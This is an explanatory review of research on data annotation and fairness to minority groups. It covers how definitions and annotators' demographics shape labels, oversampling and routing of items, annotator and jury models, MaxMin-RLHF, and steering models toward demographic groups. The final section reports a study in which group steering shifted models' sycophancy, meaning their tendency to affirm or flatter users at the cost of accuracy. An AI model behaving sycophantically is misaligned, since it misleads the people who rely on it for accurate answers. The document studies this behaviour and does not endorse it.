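Giving people a short definition did not increase agreement. They disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own views, so they probably relied on their own views too. A team that writes two sentences of instructions may therefore be collecting opinions even if it believes it has set a rule.

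The detailed guidelines kept differences between groups small. When a panel of 20 splits evenly on a post, 100 of its 190 pairs of annotators disagree, or 53%. Under the guidelines, only 6.3% of pairs disagreed on average. So if we divide the panel into any two equal groups, such as men and women, the share of each group that called a post hateful could differ by at most 12 percentage points on average. When annotators gave their own views, the limit was 50 points. The study did not measure the actual differences between demographic groups.

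Annotators can agree on labels that are still unfair. If the guidelines define hate speech too narrowly to cover insults to journalists, annotators who follow them will agree that "presstitutes" isn't hate speech. An Indian journalist who joins as an annotator would have to follow the same guidelines, but could change the label by helping to write them. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in writing them. Written guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read and challenge them, if the company publishes them.

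Even detailed rules can't cover every post, so annotators still use some personal judgment. The researchers cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. They therefore recommend a diverse group of annotators even when everyone applies the same rule.

A social media company needs consistent labels to enforce a policy, but it can still use both approaches. It can first ask different groups what they find hateful, use their answers to write the policy, and then have annotators apply it.

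### Whether definitions matter more than annotators' traits

An experiment on media bias allows a direct comparison between the effects of instructions and of annotators' views. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people in the United States each rate six news articles, from a set of 300, for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, the researchers took three concepts from earlier research and wrote a short and a long definition of each, which made 24 definitions in all. They randomly assigned each person one definition per kind of bias.

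One definition of "linguistic bias" described loaded words, such as writing that police "crushed a mob" instead of "dispersed the crowd". Another described grammar that hides who is responsible, and a third described demeaning labels such as "junkies". The average ratings under these definitions were 3.8, 3.4 and 3.0. The effects were smaller for the other kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | Largest difference between definitions | Variance explained by the choice of concept | Krippendorff's alpha under the same definition |
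|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.8 points | 4.4% | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.3 points | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| Context (e.g. leaving out relevant facts) | 0.2 points | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| Political | 0.2 points | 0.3% | 0.56 |

Longer definitions changed the average only for linguistic bias, and by less than the choice of concept did. This is consistent with the large effect of detailed guidelines on hate speech labels, because the longer definitions added examples of the same idea but no rules for difficult cases. The question also began with "In my opinion", which invites people to use their own judgment.

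After accounting for the definitions, the researchers found that political orientation and attitudes to gender shifted ratings by less than 0.10 points. Taken at face value, changing the definition shifted ratings by two to eight times that limit.

That comparison probably overstates the importance of definitions. The paper doesn't specify what difference between people the limit of 0.10 refers to. Participants rated their politics from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). If the limit applies to each step, the most liberal and most conservative participants could differ by up to 0.7 points, nearly as much as the largest effect of a definition. If it applies to one standard deviation (2.28 steps), they could differ by up to about 0.3 points.

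Political differences can also cancel out across articles. The researchers chose articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If conservatives see more bias than liberals do in left-wing articles and less in right-wing ones, the two groups' averages may be almost equal. A better test would estimate the effect of politics separately for each kind of outlet. The comparison also leaves out race and nationality, so it can't show that definitions matter more than those traits.

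Other datasets also don't clearly show whether instructions or annotators matter more in general. The choice of concept explained between 0.3% and 4.4% of the variance in these ratings, while annotators' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% in the ten datasets that Hu and Collier examined. This comparison is only rough because those datasets involve different tasks.

Definitions deserve extra attention when a team uses language models as annotators. When models rated linguistic bias, changing the concept moved GPT-4o's average rating by up to 1.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by up to 1.1 points. Wessel and colleagues tested four models and found that most of the effects were larger than those on people, though one small model's ratings for gender bias barely moved.

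A large effect of definitions also doesn't mean that a new definition will reduce design bias. If it raises every group's ratings by 0.8 points, the gap between groups stays the same. To find out whether the gap changes, a team can run a pilot in which people from each group rate the same items under one of two randomly assigned definitions. These are invented results:

| Average rating | Definition A | Definition B |
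|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Group 2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| **Gap** | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Definition B reduces the gap by 0.5 points. If the pilot is large enough to rule out chance, much of the original gap depended on the wording of the instructions. But the smaller gap may not be an improvement, because definition B may have stopped group 2 from reporting a problem that group 1 doesn't see. Before adopting definition B, the team should ask people in group 2 which items they would have rated differently under definition A, and why.

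## How to recruit annotators from minority groups and use their labels

When a majority vote decides every label, a small group has almost no influence, even if the team recruits annotators in proportion to each group's share of the population.

### The arithmetic of proportional recruitment

Suppose 12% of a project's annotators belong to a group, and each item goes to five annotators at random. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is 0.88⁵, or 53%, so about 47% of items have at least one member. Members can decide a vote by themselves only if there are at least three of them, which has a probability of:

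10 × 0.12³ × 0.88² + 5 × 0.12⁴ × 0.88 + 0.12⁵ = 0.014

They are therefore the majority of annotators on about 1.4% of items. If every member of the group recognizes "presstitute" as an insult and nobody else does, majority voting will flag a sentence containing it about one time in 70.

Most disagreements are less extreme. For three invented items, these are the chances that at least three of the five annotators flag the item:

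| Members who would flag it | Others who would flag it | No members in the pool | Members are 12% of the pool | Members are 50% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 32% | 43% | 76% |

Proportional recruitment makes a noticeable difference only to the third item, where the other annotators are already divided. It does little for the first two, where the group notices something most other people miss.

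Hiring more annotators in the same proportion gives the group even less influence on the majority vote. With 15 annotators per item, 85% of items have at least one annotator from the group, but the group forms a majority on only about one item in 8,000. Keeping only the majority label therefore discards the extra information the team collected about the group's view.

A team that keeps a minority group's labels separate still needs enough of them. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators from two groups that disagreed on a fifth of the items. Their statistical model infers a separate label for each group while estimating how often each annotator answers carelessly. When the smaller group made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, reaching that accuracy took more than 15. Both cases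 amount to about 1.5 annotators from the smaller group per item, so their number matters more than the total number of annotators. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because copying the larger group's opinions would be right about 80% of the time.

### Oversampling, routing and separate labels

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, distinguishes an "allocation gap", in which the annotators don't match the material they label, from a "representation gap", in which merging the labels erases differences. Recruiting more members of a group, or sending them the items that concern them, narrows the allocation gap, while publishing disaggregated labels narrows the representation gap.

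Oversampling means recruiting a larger share of annotators from a group than its share of the population. A team could give every item to five members of the group and five other people. It can still estimate what the whole population thinks by weighting the two averages by each group's share of the population. For the second item in the table, 0.12 × 90% + 0.88 × 10% gives about 20% of the population, compared with 90% of the group. The team can then decide which figure should matter for its product, a choice that a simple majority vote would hide.

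Oversampling gets expensive when a team wants to cover many groups, because every item needs several annotators from each. Routing is cheaper because it sends each group only the relevant items. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of the same comments from three pools of American raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Many of the comments mentioned these groups. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they rated comments about identity, which supports choosing raters by the subject of a comment.

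However, routing works only if the team can recognize which items concern a group. A keyword search would miss "presstitute" unless someone had already added it to the search terms. Each group should therefore also receive a random sample of the remaining items. A post that concerns several groups, such as one about Black lesbians, shouldn't go only to whichever pool has space.

Neither method helps much if the team then publishes only one label per item. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the majority vote in three datasets. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label. On whether a text was positive or negative, chance-corrected agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators.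 Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

The racial gap is small, and the evidence for it may be weaker than its p-value of 0.03 suggests. The reported test implies 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once. The low agreement with so many individuals is a stronger reason than the racial gap to keep separate labels.

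Publishers can release labels in different amounts of detail. The share of annotators who chose each label shows how divided people were. Anonymous individual labels also show whether the same people keep disagreeing with the rest. Only labels linked to demographic information show whether the people who disagree belong to a particular group. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend including demographic information where developers can do so responsibly, along with an account of how they recruited annotators and assigned items.

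*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rules each demographic group seems to apply when calling content unsafe. As a compromise for teams that need a single verdict, it proposes adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority vote. Because the added rules can only make the verdict stricter, they could help a filter catch an insult that only one group recognizes, but they couldn't stop it from removing harmless posts in a dialect that outsiders misread.

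### Finding and keeping the right annotators

Inviting the right mix of people doesn't guarantee that they will take part. When Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset, their recruitment company could usually invite people with the planned demographics, but participation varied by country and age, which upset the intended balance of men and women. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help over live video calls. Teams that want older annotators should budget for this support and test the software with them first.

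Screening tests can also exclude the people a team is trying to recruit. Goyal and colleagues required at least 75% accuracy on 50 screening questions, but left out ambiguous questions about the groups in the study, so nobody failed for holding their group's view. They also limited overlap between the pools by capping African Americans at 20.1% of the LGBTQ pool, 1.5 times their share of the US population. The cap kept the groups distinct for comparison, but a team that wants to learn about Black LGBTQ people would have to recruit more of them.

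The same danger exists after annotation, when teams remove people who often disagree with the consensus. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, estimates of annotators' carefulness correlated with the true values at 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct answer, and at 0.81 for the model with separate answers for each group. It is safer to compare annotators with others from their own group, or to repeat a few items and see whether their answers stay the same.

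Language models can be unreliable substitutes for human ratings that a team can't afford to collect. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested this with ratings of sarcasm. For ethnic groups, the models' 95% confidence intervals contained the true share of "sarcastic" ratings only 41 to 76% of the time, depending on the prompt. The study's method uses a model's labels to help decide which human ratings to pay for. It collected 100 human ratings at random, used them to predict where the model was likely to be wrong, and chose another 100 accordingly. This mainly benefited the group whose ratings the model predicted worst. The method suits a limited budget, but the first batch has to include enough people from each group to reveal the model's errors.

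### Helping annotators draw on their experience

Annotators may not think about their own experience while labeling. In Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues' *Label from Somewhere* (2026), 30 crowdworkers first described how their ethnicity, gender and abilities had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, marked the passages that influenced them, and explained which parts of their identity had mattered. The researchers call this reflexive annotating.

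The explanations contained information that a demographic form would not collect. One Black woman focused on gender in the job advertisement and on ethnicity in the skincare one. Another first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. Other participants acknowledged that they knew little about disability or about the experiences of ethnic minorities.

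The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the method changed people's ratings. The method was also slow, with participants spending an average of 32 minutes on two texts. At £9 an hour, that comes to about £2.40 per text, which may be affordable for a pilot study that helps a team write its guidelines, but not for labeling a million posts.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested a procedure called AXLE with 104 people in the United States and Canada. Each person rated ten posts from a set of 30 synthetic, deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 participants read a short story about a public dispute and discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their own lives. The software turned their answers into a first-person summary, which they could reread while labeling. The other 44 were a comparison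 group and rated the posts without these steps.

On five-point scales, people who had the conversation felt that their identity was more relevant to the posts (an average of 3.35 against 2.94) and rated the posts as more harmful (3.12 against 2.78). About half of all participants had passed a screening for relevant experience, such as being a migrant for the posts about immigration. The others showed larger gains on several measures:

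| Increase with AXLE | Screened for relevant experience | Not screened for it |
|---|---|---|
| How relevant their identity felt (1–5) | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Harm rating (1–5) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Explanations that drew on their background | 20 percentage points | 38 percentage points |

Munir and colleagues conclude that positionality behaves like a state that a task can activate, not only like a fixed attribute. That is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for the difference between the two columns. People not screened for relevant experience started lower on the first and third measures, so they had more room to rise, and the third row covers only 24 participants. The researchers also used the immigration posts to finalize the procedure, then included the results from those posts in the analysis.

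The larger gains also don't justify skipping recruitment. Some heterosexual men who rated posts about gender drew on their class or the region where they grew up. Their explanations became more personal, but they still could not report how a post looks to a transgender person.

AXLE made annotators disagree more. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066, and ratings were more spread out on 20 of the 30 posts. For posts about gender, the average harm rating hardly changed while the spread increased, so some annotators became stricter and others more lenient. The researchers see this as a success because they wanted to bring out different readings. They argue that inattention doesn't explain the disagreement, since annotators didn't write shorter explanations or work faster.

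But a conversation with a chatbot could also shift people's judgments arbitrarily. Asking the same people to rate the posts again a month later would help show whether the new judgments are stable. Lower agreement means a team needs more annotators for a reliable group average. The researchers expect smaller effects on ordinary posts because they chose posts likely to divide people by background. The procedure lengthened the median session from 43.8 to 51.4 minutes, although a platform could reuse each person's summary for later tasks.

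### Datasets that communities help to build

Some communities choose the task and write the categories themselves, rather than being recruited into someone else's project. Masakhane, a grassroots research community for African languages, published translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages in 2020, with human evaluation for about a third of them. In 2021 it released MasakhaNER, a dataset of news articles in ten languages with the names labeled. Developers can use such datasets to measure how well their systems work in languages that most benchmarks leave out.

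Virginia Felkner and colleagues based WinoQueer, a 2023 benchmark, on a survey of LGBTQ people about which stereotypes harm them. The researchers turned the answers into pairs of sentences, one applying a stereotype to LGBTQ people and the other applying it to other people. Language models generally assigned a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ people. Further training on social media posts by LGBTQ people reduced this bias more than training on news articles about them.

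Community labeling has spread to other groups. Munir and colleagues cite a dataset of transphobic content labeled by transgender and nonbinary people, and a project in which people who stutter helped write the guidelines for annotating stuttered speech. Such projects show that communities can do this work, but they don't measure how much community leadership improves a dataset.

A New Zealand project shows how difficult annotation can be with few people. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023), three annotators judged whether texts generated by the older model GPT-2 portrayed Māori, Pacific and white New Zealanders positively, negatively or neutrally. All three were men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree, and one was Māori. They agreed on only 96 of 285 texts, about a third.

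Many disagreements came from the categories. The annotators had to decide whether describing someone as a janitor is negative, but labeling it that way risks treating low-paid work as shameful. A statement that Māori can read and write sounds positive, but they felt it had wider implications. Local knowledge mattered too. One text described a Māori person earning money by selling land to white people, which touches on a painful history that American benchmarks don't cover.

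One of the three annotators was Māori, a larger share than the roughly 17% of New Zealand's population who are Māori, but under a majority vote the other two could still have overruled him every time. Keeping only the texts on which everyone agreed would have removed every text on which he saw something the others missed. With only one Māori annotator, nobody can tell whether a judgment is common among Māori or particular to him. Yogarajan and colleagues decided that releasing the full dataset would be unethical given the disagreement. They recommend using several groups of annotators, each with a minority member, and discussing the texts on which the annotators disagree.

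### Objections to asking minorities for more work

A company can engage in tokenism by recruiting a few members of a group to look inclusive without changing its product. In the 12% example, it could truthfully say that members helped label nearly half of the items, even though they could outvote the other annotators on only 1.4%. A better statistic, which would expose the tokenism, is the number of final labels that would have been different without the group's ratings.

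The work can also be poorly paid. Denton and colleagues cite a survey in which crowdworkers spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly on searching for tasks, for every paid hour. That reduces a nominal $15 an hour to about $11.50. In the same survey, 94% had done work that was rejected or unpaid, although the clients could keep the data. Some projects rely on volunteers. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), nine undergraduates labeled text without pay, some because they wanted to improve AI for autistic people. They were warned about the content and could withdraw at any time. This may be justifiable for a university project, but a company that profits from people's experience has a much weaker case for not paying them.

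Routing posts about a group to annotators from that group exposes them to the most hateful of those posts. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by drawing only 30% of the comments from those that Perspective API scored above 0.6 for toxicity. They also gave raters a chatroom for support and told them they had been assigned to a rater pool based on their identity. Perspective misses some insults, so the share of abusive comments may have been higher than 30%.

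Asking people to explain their judgments can add to the distress. Some participants in Arzberger and colleagues' study were upset when recalling childhood experiences or uncomfortable thinking about their own privilege, and some gave answers of only a word or two. Munir and colleagues limited the conversation to five turns and did not press people who gave short answers about sensitive subjects. Annotators should be able to skip such questions without losing pay.

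Publishing detailed labels can compromise annotators' privacy. If the New Zealand team had published each annotator's labels and ethnicity, acquaintances of the one Māori annotator could have seen how he judged every text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) similarly warns that software that models individual annotators can capture their personal views when the pool is small. A team can publish averages for groups above a minimum size and let researchers apply for access to the rest of the data. This protects people in small groups but hides those groups from most readers, so the team should ask annotators which risk they prefer.

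A more basic objection is that annotators have no power over the project. They can choose a label, but the client chooses the categories, the payment and how the data is used. Neither oversampling nor AXLE changes that. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a procedure like theirs to steer annotators toward the labels a client wants. The best reply is to let community members make binding decisions, such as rewriting a definition or stopping a release. Each member can still speak for only part of a community, so the team should also recruit a broader sample to check whether others agree.

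### How far practice has changed

Outsiders can judge whose views a dataset contains only if its makers describe the annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but even a general term such as "crowdworkers" counted. They reported annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of tasks and any training for 18.7%.

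Reporting of personal characteristics has increased, mostly from a very low level:

| Reported about annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for education are probably too high, because the language model was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. The audit had no category for race or ethnicity, so it can't show how often papers report the characteristic behind many of the gaps in offensiveness ratings. It also selected papers that mention annotation in their title or abstract, and these may report more about their annotators than other papers do.

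Few projects preserve disagreement in their final labels. In the audit, papers described using a majority vote for 336 tasks and keeping the spread of labels for only 14. Most described no method of resolving disagreements.

In 2022, major NLP conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it substantially improved reporting right away. Reporting had been rising since 2018, increased slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. The checklist may still have helped. The earlier trend covers only four years and might have slowed anyway, and a similar checklist at another conference in 2021 may already have changed authors' habits.

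Companies have also published little about the people who rate their chatbots' answers. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic reported in 2022 that all its labelers lived in the United States, 68% were White and 10% identified as LGBTQ+. For its later Claude 3 and Claude 4 models, it described the work more generally and said that outside platforms managed the workers.

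## How to train and test a model that serves minority groups

Once a team has each annotator's labels, it has to decide how a model should learn from them. Merging the labels by majority vote removes most of a small group's influence before training starts. Other methods keep the labels separate for longer or change the training objective.

### One output per annotator

Majority voting can make labels inconsistent as well as one-sided. *Dealing with Disagreements* describes two sentences with similar content, only one of which most annotators labeled as hate speech. A model trained on such labels has to learn a distinction that perhaps no annotator made.

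The paper's alternative is an annotator model, which predicts how a particular person would label a text. A shared language model converts the text into numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator uses them to predict that person's label. The shared model is trained on everyone's labels, and each output layer is trained on one person's. On seven subjective tasks, this design matched or beat the baseline models. It also indicated which texts people disagreed about better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did, so a platform could use it to send divisive posts to human moderators.

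Predicting each rater's label separately doesn't help a minority if the team then takes a majority vote of the predictions, because the majority will still outvote the minority even if every prediction is correct. The team needs another rule, such as flagging a post when the model predicts that most raters in any one group would object.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces computation by clustering annotators who tend to agree and training one model per cluster. It reports better results than both majority voting and modeling each annotator separately. Clustering could help a minority whose members agree but have each labeled only a few texts. With too few clusters, though, a small group could end up in a cluster dominated by other people, so a team should check which clusters its minority annotators were assigned to.

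### Choosing a jury of predicted annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose whose views count by allotting seats on a jury to annotators with particular characteristics. For each new text, the software repeatedly draws annotators from the dataset to fill those seats, predicts each juror's rating and averages each jury's ratings. The final score is the median of these averages.

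Suppose Indian jurors would rate a sentence with "presstitutes" at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and other jurors would rate it at 0.5. A jury of 12 with one Indian member would give an average of 0.75, while a jury with six would give 2. If the platform removes posts that score above 1.5, the sentence stays up under the first jury and is removed under the second. Jury learning makes the allocation of seats visible, but the developer still has to justify it. The jurors' ratings are also only predictions, so giving a group more seats helps only if the model predicts its members' ratings well.

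### Demographics compared with individual identity

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information improves these predictions, using 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people in the United States. They took the model with one output per annotator and added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women, for example, shared a layer. In a control version, they shuffled people among the groups, which kept the extra layers but broke their link to demographics.

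| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, with 100 as a perfect score. None of the differences between the models was statistically significant. Scores in different rows cannot be compared, because the groups mostly rated different comments. There were only 23 nonbinary annotators, and the scores for this group varied widely between runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit for them.

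The individual outputs may already have captured anything a person's demographics could reveal. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans across five tasks. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics, ID number, or both.

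For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers helped much more, and adding demographics to them made no substantial difference. For new people, demographics and ID numbers improved predictions negligibly, if at all, over the text alone. An ID number can't help predict the ratings of someone new, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

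The researchers found that the improvement from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. His demographics identify him, so the model can learn his habits from his other ratings. There was no consistent improvement for annotators with common profiles.

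This can mislead teams that want to serve minorities, whose members are more likely to have unusual profiles in a mostly White sample. A team that tests its model only on annotators it saw in training may conclude that the model has learned how older Black men judge, when it has learned how one man judges. The researchers mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. But predictions did not improve for new people, which makes the name-tag explanation more likely.

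Results vary between studies. According to the 2025 paper, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that annotators' demographics improved individual predictions, while ID numbers made those predictions worse than using the text alone. A team should therefore compare these approaches on its own data, keeping some annotators entirely out of training.

### When demographic information helps

Wang and colleagues offer a reason for the mixed results: most studies try to predict individuals, whereas demographics are more useful for predicting averages. They split the expected squared error in predicting the average rating of n people into two parts:

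expected error = error in predicting systematic differences + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of personal differences that demographics don't explain. If σ² is 0.20 and demographic information lowers the error in the systematic part from 0.05 to 0.03, the total error for one person falls from 0.25 to 0.23, or 8%. For the average of 20 people, it falls from 0.06 to 0.04, or 33%.

The researchers tested nine language models on three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings. In one version, the model received the annotator's profile. In another, it also had to write out how the text might affect someone with that profile before predicting a rating.

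| Predicting | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (F1, higher is better) | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| Group averages (squared error, lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Average of all annotators (squared error, lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

When the researchers trained four smaller models for the task, profiles made individual predictions slightly worse but still improved both kinds of average. Demographic prompts are therefore better for roughly estimating a group's reaction than for personalizing a product.

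Some of the improvement may have little to do with particular groups, because mentioning someone's background seems to make models expect more disagreement. Without profiles, the models estimated that 37.1% of the items would draw objections from fewer than 10% of people. With profiles and reasoning, that share fell to 25.6%, closer to the true share of 16.8%. Repeating the test with shuffled profiles, as in the 2023 experiment, would show how much of the improvement depends on giving the model the right profile.

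The models were much worse at recognizing which texts would affect a group unusually strongly or weakly. Even with reasoning, they were less than four percentage points better than chance at predicting whether the effect would be unusually strong or unusually weak. A team shouldn't expect a demographic prompt to find insults that a minority recognizes and other people miss.

### Which people annotator models predict badly

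A person's past comments can be more informative than their demographics. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum where people judge whether a poster behaved badly. Their data contained about 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 people. They used different selections of each person's other comments to predict that person's verdicts on new situations.

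| Information about the person | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Up to five comments that disclose demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6 |

The accuracy figures are unimpressive because a model that always predicted a verdict in the author's favor would be right about 70% of the time. That model's macro F1 would be only about 41, however, and similar comments clearly improved macro F1.

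Three quarters of these similar comments matched none of the researchers' search patterns for demographics, attitudes, experiences or relationships. People's reactions to similar situations apparently predicted their next verdict better than their descriptions of themselves did. This approach could serve a minority user without assuming that they share their group's typical view. But it needs a history of relevant comments, which new users don't have, and people may not want a company to search theirs. Henderson and colleagues also warn that someone could use such models to write messages that provoke a targeted person or group.

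People with unusual opinions are still hard to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people labeled the same texts differently. Squared error, as a share of the scale's squared range, was 0.025 higher for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a 100-point scale, that increase would raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25.

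The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference, which is surprising because more labels should reveal more about someone's habits. But the study is correlational, so it doesn't show what would happen if a team collected more labels from the same people.

The researchers interpret the result as a bias toward people with popular opinions. But careless annotators also disagree with everyone, and no algorithm can predict random answers. Giving annotators some items twice would help separate the two explanations.

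Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement among annotators. This could make the models appear more accurate while serving minorities worse, because labels that follow a narrow rule are easy to predict even when the rule leaves out some insults.

### Averaging and protecting the worst-served group

Even a perfect annotator model leaves open what the product should do when people want different things. Suppose a team can release one of two versions and has scored how well each serves its users, from 0 to 1:

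| | 90% of users | 10% of users | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Option B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.7 |

A team that maximizes the average picks option A, while one that protects the worst-served group picks option B. Option A gives the minority a product that is useless to it. Compared with A, option B gives each majority user 0.3 points less and each minority user 0.8 points more. Among 100 users, the 90 in the majority lose 27 points in total and the 10 in the minority gain 8.

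More data could make these figures more precise, but how much a loss to one person matters compared with a gain to another is a value judgment. B has the higher weighted total only if each minority user counts more than 27/8, or about 3.4, times as much as each majority user. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum score for every group and choose the version with the highest average among those that meet it. The choice of minimum is also a value judgment, and the people who would bear the losses should help make it.

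Training on pooled preference data makes a similar choice without anyone discussing it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyzed what happens when developers fit a single reward model to choices from several groups. With unlimited data, the reward model reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Its settings differ from those that would suit a particular group by at least:

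ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of other groups, and D is the upper limit on the size of the numbers that represent the texts. The minimum mismatch is larger for groups that supply less of the feedback or have more distinctive preferences. With ε and D unchanged, it is 1.8 times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the feedback as for one that supplies half. Collecting more data in the same proportions won't remove it.

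The researchers also proved that a chatbot trained with such a reward model serves the group less well than one trained for that group alone. In a demonstration with film reviews, most of the feedback favored positive text and a minority favored concise text. The trained model wrote very positive text that did not reflect the preference for conciseness.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it applies only to a reward model that has no information about whose preferences to follow. If the prompt includes a user's preference for short answers, a single reward model can learn to score short answers highly for that user.

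Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting several reward models instead. Their method estimates which group each person's choices fit best, refits each group's reward model, and repeats these two steps. It then trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group score. They report that this outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small by current standards.

Protecting the worst-served group can go wrong when that group has little data, because training may then fit the accidental preferences of a few people. It can also go wrong when the group's members disagree so much that no single model could score above 0.5 with them. Training may then keep prioritizing that group while another group's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. To avoid this, a team can compare each group's score with the best score any model could achieve for it, and reduce the largest gap.

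### Steering a model toward a group

If different people can receive different outputs, the team may not have to choose one option for everyone. Giving option A to the 90% and option B to the 10% would produce an average of 0.98 and leave no group below 0.8. This could work for a writing assistant, but it works less well for a forum's filter, which usually keeps or removes a post for everyone.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, steered four language models toward 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used opinion surveys to find each group's most common answer to each question. They compared three methods: naming the group in the prompt, training the model to imitate replies that defend the group's answer (supervised fine-tuning), and training it to prefer those replies over ones that defend other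 answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO).

On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the researchers checked how often a model chose the target group's answer and how often it chose another group's:

| Method | Target group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
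| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Naming the group had almost no effect. DPO had a clear effect, but the models still matched the group's answer less than half the time.

DPO brought the models closer to every group, but not equally. The improvement was 6.3 percentage points larger for women than for men, and 6.1 points larger for Democrats than for Republicans, even though the two groups in each pair had the same amount of training data. A company that offers steered versions to everyone could therefore improve the product for every group and still widen the gaps between them.

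Steering also changed how the models behaved on unrelated tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. One test used posts from Reddit in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four base models more affirming toward these posters, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less affirming. But the models trained on Democrats' answers abandoned fewer correct factual answers when a user objected, so they did not become more agreeable in every respect.

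Averaging the seven measures of sycophancy hid 50% to 70% of the movement because the measures changed in different directions. Nine of the 52 models trained with DPO looked almost unchanged on average, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation. A team should therefore check each side effect separately.

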